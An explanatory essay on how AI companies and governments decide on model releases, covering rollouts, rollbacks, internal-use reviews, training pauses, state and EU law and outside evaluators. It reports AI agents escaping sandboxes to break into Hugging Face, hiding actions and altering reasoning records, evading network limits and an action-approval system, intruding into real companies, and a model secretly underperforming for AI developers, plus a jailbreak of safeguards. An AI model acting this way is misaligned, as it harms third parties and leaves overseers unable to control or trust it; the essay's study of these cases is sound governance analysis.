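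Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Both models went offline on June 12 under a US government order, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker public models could find the same flaws, but the company still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

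After that, Anthropic mostly widened access one capability at a time. In August it retrained the biology classifier, which cut fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argued that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explained that the model's next version could look for software flaws but not write code to exploit them. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals. It still required vetting for access to its less restricted models, including the latest, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

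The sequence did some good even if the June safeguards were weaker than Anthropic believed. Defenders had two months to find and fix flaws with the tool before the public got a related model, whereas a simple delay would have given them the same time without it. Anthropic also put money into the problem it had discovered, offering $35 million in credits to organisations helping to secure open-source software, with patching among the priorities (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

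### Users as test subjects

The argument for learning from real use is that company staff can't imagine everything that hundreds of millions of people will do with a product, and are unlikely to have tests for conversations they don't expect. After the trouble with GPT-4o, OpenAI acknowledged that its tests would sometimes lag behind what it learned in practice. It hadn't fully realized, for example, how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

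The objection to staged rollouts is that users become test subjects without agreeing to it. Volunteers in a medical trial learn about the risks and can refuse to take part, but someone in an A/B test of a chatbot may not even know there is a new version. Accepting a company's terms of service is weak consent to an experiment, and people who don't use the product but may be harmed by it, such as victims of a cyberattack, don't consent at all.

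Both staged rollouts and immediate full launches expose people to a new version's faults without asking them, but a full launch exposes far more people. This is a good reason to prefer a staged rollout, but it doesn't justify keeping the trial secret. OpenAI promised in 2025 to add an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates. Using volunteers solves much of the consent problem, but they tend to be enthusiasts, so a fault that mainly hurts lonely or unwell people might not appear among them. A company may need an opt-in stage first and then a stage with randomly chosen users, who are told that the version is new and can easily return to the old one.

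Anthropic faced a related objection after disclosing in Fable 5's original system card that the model would deliberately give worse help to people developing frontier language models, without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the passage reproduced by Willison (2026). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits "appalling" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic apologised within days and made the limits visible, though Willison thought it should have dropped them altogether.

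This kind of secrecy also makes the evidence from a rollout less reliable. If users don't know that the company has weakened an answer on purpose, they may report the weakness as a fault, or blame their own work and report nothing.

### Withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o

A rollback withdraws a released model or feature, usually by restoring the earlier version. OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how quickly a company can do this when it runs the model on its own computers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable:

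- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began the rollout.
- **Friday, April 25:** It completed the rollout.
- **Sunday, April 27:** After two days of monitoring, staff concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt to reduce the flattery.
- **Monday, April 28:** They began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had fully restored the old model about four days after the new one reached everyone. Replacing the model took a day because staff were trying to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The prompt change was much faster, and OpenAI says it removed much of the harm.

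User feedback and other early signs from inside the company prompted OpenAI to withdraw the update. The update had already passed a small A/B test with real users, which OpenAI had taken as a reason to launch. A larger test might only have made OpenAI more confident, because the fault was common and many users liked it. Users' written complaints were better evidence than ratings, but they became hard to ignore only after the full release.

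Going from a small test to all users in two days also left little time for such complaints. If OpenAI had limited the new version to 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users that weekend, about 5 million people would have received it, probably still enough for some to complain publicly. OpenAI thought the update was fairly subtle and didn't announce it prominently, so users had to work out that the model had changed.

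A rollback fixes the product but can't undo the effects of bad advice that people have already followed, as some of OpenAI's users had over the weekend. It also requires a working earlier version that users will accept. Rolling back quickly is easier than rolling back after months of use, when some people will have grown attached to the newer model, as they had to GPT-4o by the time GPT-5 replaced it.

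### Published weights can't be recalled

None of this works for an open-weight model. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computer, copy it and pass it on. The developer can delete the download page, but not the copies. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said after the GPT-4o rollback, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back." Users can also remove the developer's filters and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Some users see the permanence as an advantage, since no company or government can take away a model they rely on.

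A developer can still stage an open-weight release until it publishes the weights. It can first offer the model through its own service, where it can monitor use and roll the model back. A short period there gives the developer time to find common faults, but probably not to learn what skilled attackers would do with the weights. The decision to publish then needs stricter criteria than an ordinary launch, and reviewers should assume that someone will remove every safeguard that can be removed.

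A developer can also leave dangerous material, such as texts on cyberattacks, out of the training data. This suits open-weight models better than a filter, which users can simply switch off.

The protection may still be small. Suppose the removal lowers a new model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, and the developer's previous model scored 30%. The removal then undoes only a sixth of the improvement (10 of 60 percentage points). Much of what makes a model good at hacking is ordinary programming skill, which a developer has good reason to keep. Someone with the weights can also train the model on the missing material.

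## Decisions before launch: training and internal use

A safety review just before release can come too late to stop a model from being stolen or misbehaving inside the company, where it has often been running for weeks or months. Developers train and test it with tools that let it run code. Employees then use it for their own work, sometimes with more access to the company's systems than any customer would get.

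Anthropic gave employees an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing the model. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, staff came to use it "quite broadly", often with more freedom and less supervision than they had given earlier models. The model was unusually reliable, but in rare cases it took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. The review before the April release couldn't undo anything the model had already done at Anthropic, though it could still limit which outsiders got access.

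Some models never reach a launch review. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that did the most to break into Hugging Face in July 2026 was an internal prototype "not intended for release". Even a perfect safety review before general release would not have stopped it.

### What OpenAI approved before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. Hundreds of them joined an attack, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*.

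OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened before the test but doesn't name anyone who approved it. Staff had tested and validated the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agents ran. On July 5 they opened a security investigation because the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service. They fixed the problems they knew about and restarted the tests, but by July 8 the agents had found a way back onto the internet.

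The restart was in effect a safety approval, but the people deciding on it did not have all the evidence available within the company. In late May, another team had seen an agent gain forbidden internet access and communicate with other agents on an improvised message board. The leaders handling the July problem did not know about the board. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of the early signals should have prompted a faster response.

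OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have, as testers often do, because refusals would lower the model's score. Monitoring would not have affected the score, but OpenAI didn't monitor this test either. It already monitored many large training runs and most of the coding agents that employees used. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the system with knowledge of this attack.

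The existing rules may also not have covered tests. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to guard against misbehaviour by a model rated High for cybersecurity before employees use it on a large scale. It isn't clear that a test counts as use, just as it wasn't clear in 2022 that Microsoft's trial in India counted as a release.

OpenAI made several changes in the following weeks:

- It required monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools for any purpose.
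- It cleared research jobs to restart one by one, giving priority to work on safety and alignment.
- It began writing clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.
- It told staff to pause the activity behind any of the most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

The 30-minute rule is probably the most important of these for release decisions of any kind, because the run stops unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue, whereas at most gates a reviewer who wants to stop something has to make the case. The rule will also stop some harmless work, and monitoring takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI put at roughly 20% of what the monitored activity uses.

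Outsiders examined the decisions only afterwards. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. In October, METR and Redwood also published a pilot review from earlier in the year, in which they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

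### When someone else runs the test

Claude models also entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July and a fourth by early September. An outside partner ran the tests in the first three cases, and a mistake in the network settings had left the models connected to the internet, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Two of the companies didn't notice the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

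The models believed, or had been told, that their environment was simulated. In its September assessment, Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. That is a fault in the models, but a basic network check before each test would have prevented the harm. It isn't clear whether Anthropic or its partner was responsible for that check, or whether anyone had to sign off on it.

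OpenAI had a similar problem with Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that models in one of its tests had exploited a real website because of another misconfiguration. Developers use outside testers partly to get independent results, but a tester can make mistakes that the developer's own staff would have caught. Approval before a test therefore has to cover the tester's equipment as well as the model.

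Anthropic found the first three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 records of past tests. Qianlong reports that the company then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, froze the settings of some training environments and paused non-essential training. These changes are substantial, but none of them specifies who approves a test.

### The warning from Alan Chan and Sam Manning

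Two researchers at GovAI, an AI policy think tank, argued that the problem went beyond a few bad tests. One of them, Alan Chan, said at a briefing in Washington on September 29 that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan thought that insufficient red-teaming and running models without cyber safeguards might have contributed to some recent incidents, but he didn't say which ones.

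His colleague Sam Manning added that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hide what they had done and alter records of their reasoning. If so, a company can't rely on reading those records after an accident to make up for weak controls.

Both companies had already acknowledged gaps in particular cases. OpenAI had said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the July test, and Anthropic had said its models ran without the monitoring and classifiers that protect the public versions. Gioino also notes that OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder had just written a paper with the two researchers, so the companies can't easily dismiss them as hostile outsiders.

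Alan Chan also suggested that the tests published before a release may not represent how companies have used a model. A system card may accurately describe a product with filters, refusal training and monitoring, while employees are using the same model with some of those protections switched off.

### Reviews before employees get a model

Anthropic introduced a safety review for internal use with Mythos Preview. Before staff could use the model widely as an agent, a team from the company's alignment, interpretability and security groups had 24 hours to look for dangerous behaviour. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* draws attention to this review, which IST thinks others had overlooked.

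The team ran about a dozen assessments at once and found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing harmful aims of its own. But Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that the review had missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only after employees began using the model under monitoring. Nearly all the severe incidents involved early versions. Anthropic planned to repeat and improve the review for later models.

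One day is very little time to look for rare faults. Suppose the team had watched the model complete 5,000 realistic tasks without a serious fault. By the 3/*n* rule, the fault rate could still be as high as 0.06%, which would mean as many as 12 serious faults a day if employees gave the model 20,000 tasks daily. A longer review would help, but some problems will appear only in real work, so a company also needs to widen internal access in stages and monitor each stage. It isn't clear who at Anthropic could have blocked internal use if the team had disagreed about the results.

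OpenAI reported in the GPT-6 Astra card that it had added an alignment test that models must pass before internal use. It has also withdrawn a model from its own staff. In a separate case, OpenAI paused internal deployment of an unreleased model that worked on long tasks, because the model had learned to work around a system that approved its actions. OpenAI then created new tests from the failures it had seen and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of judging each one separately. It is useful to find faults at this stage because withdrawing a model from employees is much easier than withdrawing it from customers.

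OpenAI's written policies are less firm about internal use than about release. Apart from narrower rules for High models, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with the law, covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. It allows OpenAI to approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI has to record its reasons, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group. The framework says that OpenAI won't deploy a model if the risk is too high, but it is less explicit about whether development has to stop.

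Google's main trigger for a full assessment is a model's first external deployment. In September 2025, Google DeepMind said it would also require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before large internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for speeding up AI research. Even if they are never released, these models could do harm by helping the company build more dangerous models faster than it can check them.

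Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all accepted that internal use can need its own approval, but they review different things, so a model that passed one review might fail another. Anthropic's team looked for bad behaviour in one model, OpenAI's legal framework concentrates on models evading oversight, and Google's rule depends on what a model can do for AI research.

### OpenAI stops training twice

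A company can also review safety before training a model and decide whether to go ahead. By the time a model is ready for employees to use, the company has already paid to train it and has to protect it from theft. Deciding not to train it avoids both problems, but the company has to make that decision without being able to test the model.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until smaller experiments had produced more evidence of alignment. In an interview quoted on thezvi, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

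The new controls partly failed on September 20, when a model in training got past the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and Qianlong reports that human reviewers received it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). If this was one of the most severe alerts, staff should have stopped the run within about half an hour.

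OpenAI announced on September 25 that it had again paused training of its most capable models. Kahn reports that the company said it would resume only after doing more red-teaming and confirming that it had closed the gap in its controls. It also decided to abandon the affected run and start a new one. The pause didn't affect ChatGPT or the models OpenAI sold to developers.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the incident. It had cut the training environments off from the internet and set teams of AI agents to try to break out of them. BNN Bloomberg reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. Employees also regained use of the most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI announced the restart three weeks later in *Securing our frontier model training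 environment*.

The requirement to close the gap was fairly precise, because the gap was either closed or it wasn't. But OpenAI didn't say how much red-teaming would be enough or what result would keep training stopped, and it judged for itself whether it had met both requirements. Still, the pause was costly, and the company found flaws that it might otherwise have missed.

Both pauses also came after something had gone wrong. They show that OpenAI will stop training after an accident, which is valuable, but a gate is supposed to stop a project before an accident happens.

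### Anthropic delays its next model

In November 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until January, though no accident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive phase of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Dario Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided to require better security for the model's weights and better alignment than it then had. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Lotz reports that Amodei would extend it if necessary.

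Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, but says Anthropic would stop if it believed AI couldn't be built safely.

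The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, produced a much smaller estimate for the same six-week delay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought the group's model slightly understated the effect. The delay covers one pretraining run, so Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods and existing models in the meantime, and they may recover much of the lost time once the run begins.

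Amodei is measuring how much Anthropic sacrifices commercially by delaying six weeks, while Lifland is measuring how much the delay changes when dangerous AI arrives. The sacrifice may be large even if the delay makes almost no difference to that timing. Amodei's measure is more relevant to whether safety can override Anthropic's other aims. Lifland's is better for judging how much safer the delay makes everyone else, although it leaves out the direct benefit of making the weights harder to steal.

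Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic is giving up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its computing power on the later phases of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. Neither had evidence. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by publishing the standard the next model must meet before pretraining can start.

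### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". During that time, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

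During the wait, staff can still use the model for other work, including safety research. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier, so the rule has the same weakness as the triggers for launch reviews.

A waiting period is weaker than a gate because the model doesn't have to pass any test. If testers find a serious fault on day 10, the rule itself doesn't stop Anthropic from using the model for capabilities research on day 15. The two weeks could still be useful if staff spend them testing and someone has the authority to extend them. Staff would have 14 times as long as the team that reviewed Mythos Preview had.

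Lifland thinks the wait would matter more than the pretraining delay if Anthropic kept it up as progress accelerated. He estimates that it would cause a delay of about two weeks for AI that can fully automate AI research, and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. He welcomes the experiment but wants a longer wait.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. He considers even this generous, because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. Lifland's lower figures reflect a similar point, since researchers can keep working with older models while they wait for the new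 one.

Amodei agrees that 14 days is short. He has proposed a law requiring frontier companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of most white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. In his view, a company that believes it may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

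## Outside checks on a company's release decision

Only an outsider could impose Amodei's longer wait on all AI companies at once. Governments now have some influence over releases, and independent evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of these outsiders can inspect a model or publish findings about it, but few can stop a launch.

| Outside check | What outsiders can see | Power over a release |
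|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public report, no later than release | None; the state can sue for fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A similar report, plus a filing about the company | None on safety grounds |
| The EU's AI Act | Documents, and the model itself if the Commission evaluates it | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| US Executive Order 14409 | The model, for up to 30 days, if the company agrees | None |
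| US export controls | No regular inspection | Forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Evidence inside the company | None; they can publish |

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

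A large developer must also publish a report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. A company that released a model of this size today and published the card weeks later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would probably break the law. But a company can publish the report at launch, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand.

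The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't limit how much of that risk a company may accept. Because each developer is held to its own framework, one with a strict framework can violate the law by doing something a lax framework would allow, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Companies can also change their frameworks, and they have 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. This seems to let a company loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule and explain afterwards.

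Only California's attorney general can sue to enforce these rules, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A fine of that size would be about 0.0015% of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in a single funding round in May 2026. The ban on materially false or misleading statements may matter more, because it gives a company's lawyers a reason to check the claims in its system cards. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The office can learn about models the public has never heard of, but the law gives it no power to stop their use.

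New York's law is similar to California's. The governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have set a must-meet criterion by forbidding large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment replaced the operative part of the law, leaving out that ban and relying on disclosure instead.

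The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The Act also gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

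New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state opened registration on November 10, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The governor has suggested the state could also require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It isn't clear that the act allows this, since it mentions extra reporting and publication rules but not controls on the models themselves. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

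### The EU can order a withdrawal

The EU's AI Act requires a company that provides a general-purpose model with systemic risk to test the model, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. The company must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

The Act sets no pass mark for release, but a code of practice from July 2025 adds some detail. Companies that sign it promise to define levels of risk in measurable terms, and to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each company sets its own levels and makes its own judgement. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

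The code also requires signatories to write a report for each model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable, what could make that conclusion wrong, how they decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders contributed to the decision. The European Commission's AI Office normally receives the report by the time of launch, though a company acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The company doesn't have to wait for officials to agree before launching, but they can read its reasons in more detail than California requires it to disclose.

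Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

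This power is much closer to a veto than anything in the state laws, but the Commission will usually use it after launch, because it needs time to gather evidence and the company has a right to respond. The power also covers only the EU market. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so it is uncertain how far the Commission could act over an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

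### Thirty days, if the company agrees

The US has no comparable federal law. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models qualify.

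A participating developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These partners would often get a model well before the public does, so the review would have to start early. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, went to selected organisations on April 7, so a full 30-day review would have had to begin on March 8, 12 days after Anthropic first gave the model to its own staff.

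Under this arrangement, the government can inspect a model and help choose its first users, but it can't refuse the release. The order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement. LaCasse reports in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review. Trump declined to sign a version in May. He said that the US was leading China and "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

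### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The administration forced a model off the market ten days after signing an order that ruled out compulsory approval. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) collects reports that the White House told Anthropic at about 1 p.m. on June 12 to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within roughly 90 minutes. A written directive from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m.

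The directive relied on export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the US or working for Anthropic, from using the two models. Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone three days after launching them.

The government was reacting to the jailbreak found by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about it, and the NSA checked the finding and agreed that the safeguards were vulnerable. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that Amodei had played down the problem and refused to fix it.

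Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a different account, saying that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

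Both sides may have described the same demonstration accurately. A narrow jailbreak can be a sign of a wider weakness, which would justify some alarm. But an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that produces only what other models produce without one, and Anthropic's comparison is directly relevant to that point. Without the NSA's analysis, outsiders can't tell whether the agency found something worse.

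The directive was also a poor match for the danger. Its wording would have let Americans keep using the models, even though a jailbreak works just as well for them. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using them, including some who might have been able to help fix the problem.

*US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) raised the possibility that the June directive was political retribution. In February, the administration had banned federal agencies from using Claude after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A federal judge blocked the ban in March, finding signs of illegal retaliation, but an appeals court sided with the military in April. These events don't prove that the June directive was retaliation, but the suspicion was hard to dispel because the government had published no standard that Fable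 5 had failed.

Talks began at the Commerce Department on June 15. eWeek reported that officials were willing to let Fable 5 return but wanted the jailbreak fixed to their satisfaction first. Anthropic trained the new classifier, and the model came back on July 1, after 19 days offline. The directive therefore worked as a hold, and the government judged whether Anthropic had met the condition for lifting it.

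### What a veto after launch can do

Anthropic's internal reviewers had approved Fable 5, but the US government overruled them. Anthropic disagreed publicly but complied within hours, so the government had a real veto in this case. The episode also showed the limits of testing before launch, since, according to Anthropic, the government had helped red-team the safeguards.

A veto at this stage has serious drawbacks, however. Customers had begun to rely on the model, and anyone who wanted to misuse it had already had three days to do so. A veto also doesn't work on a model whose weights the public can download. If the objection had been raised a week earlier, it could have led to the same new classifier without the model being withdrawn.

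An unexplained veto also gives other companies little help in deciding what to release, because they can't design tests around a standard they haven't seen. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the directive, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality. Considering this may be sound legal advice, but nationality checks wouldn't make a model harder to jailbreak.

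The government also asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company agreed. Restricting a model from the start does less damage than withdrawing it later, because nobody loses a product they already use. But a request is harder to assess than an order. OpenAI could in principle have refused, although refusing is risky if the government can find another legal way to take a model offline. Because the company agreed, there was no ruling for a court or the public to examine. A voluntary review can be nearly compulsory in practice, without the protections a law would provide.

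### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators have less power than governments but may see more of a company's work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

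In November, OpenAI described agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two are METR and Apollo Research. The others are Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

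Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access, but bank examiners work for a public agency that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only report what it finds. Neither company has given its evaluators the power to stop a launch.

Even so, an evaluator inside the company can check things that an outside tester of a finished model can't. Depending on the scope, the evaluator might learn how staff use an unreleased model, or whether a system card leaves out a test that worried the reviewers. Executives who expect a critical report may also be less willing to override a warning. But the report may come too late for the public to act on it. If an evaluator finds a serious fault a week before launch and agrees to hold the report for 30 days, customers will use the model for about three weeks before they can read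 about it.

Evaluators also need staff to talk to them openly, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have discouraged staff from doing so. Because the companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily, they might narrow them after an embarrassing report.

A White House accord may spread outside scrutiny to more companies. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk, signed it with Trump on September 29. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies agreed to set up internal controls and have an independent auditor assess whether they work. A committee of each company's board will evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which leaves unclear what happens to a company that breaks it. An auditor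 could confirm that a company follows its release procedure even if that procedure lets the chief executive approve any release.

### Should a regulator be able to block a release?

Some people want the law to give the government a veto over releases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that the US should regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. An independent tester would have to examine every model above a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release.

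The strongest argument for outside regulation is that it addresses the weak points in companies' own reviews. A regulator doesn't lose revenue when a launch is late, and a company's chief executive can't replace the regulator's staff. A shared rule also weakens the excuse that a rival will go ahead anyway, which Anthropic used when it dropped its promise to pause. Foreign rivals might still escape the rule, but no company selling in the US could gain by skipping the tests.

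Amodei's proposal is deliberately narrow. It wouldn't have stopped the flattering version of GPT-4o or Grok's image editing, because neither problem falls under the four risks it covers. A broader veto would catch more harms but also give officials more power over what chatbots may say.

Political misuse is the most serious objection, as the Fable 5 case shows. An official who can block a dangerous model might also block one from a company that has criticised the government, or approve an ally's model too easily. Amodei acknowledges this danger and wants safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's June statement called for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Published standards and quick court appeals would help, though judges often defer to the government on national security. Albergotti argues that Anthropic bears some responsibility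 for the government's overreaction because it had lobbied harder than anyone for officials to take AI's dangers seriously. But the government acted without the law Anthropic wanted, so rejecting that law wouldn't remove the government's power.

Secrecy makes it harder to detect when a regulator misuses its power. Regulators have good reasons to keep some evidence confidential, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. Under Order 14409, even the tests used to decide which models qualify for review are classified. A regulator could show its full evidence to the company and to a judge, then publish a summary once the company had fixed the fault. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic says it didn't receive the details in writing.

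Companies also fear delay, which is a bigger problem when releases are closer together. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart. A 30-day review would take 40% of that time, and a 90-day review of the first model would still be running when the second was ready. Reviewers could do some of their work while the company runs its own tests, but the model might change afterwards. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that regulation can reduce a product's benefits as well as its harms.

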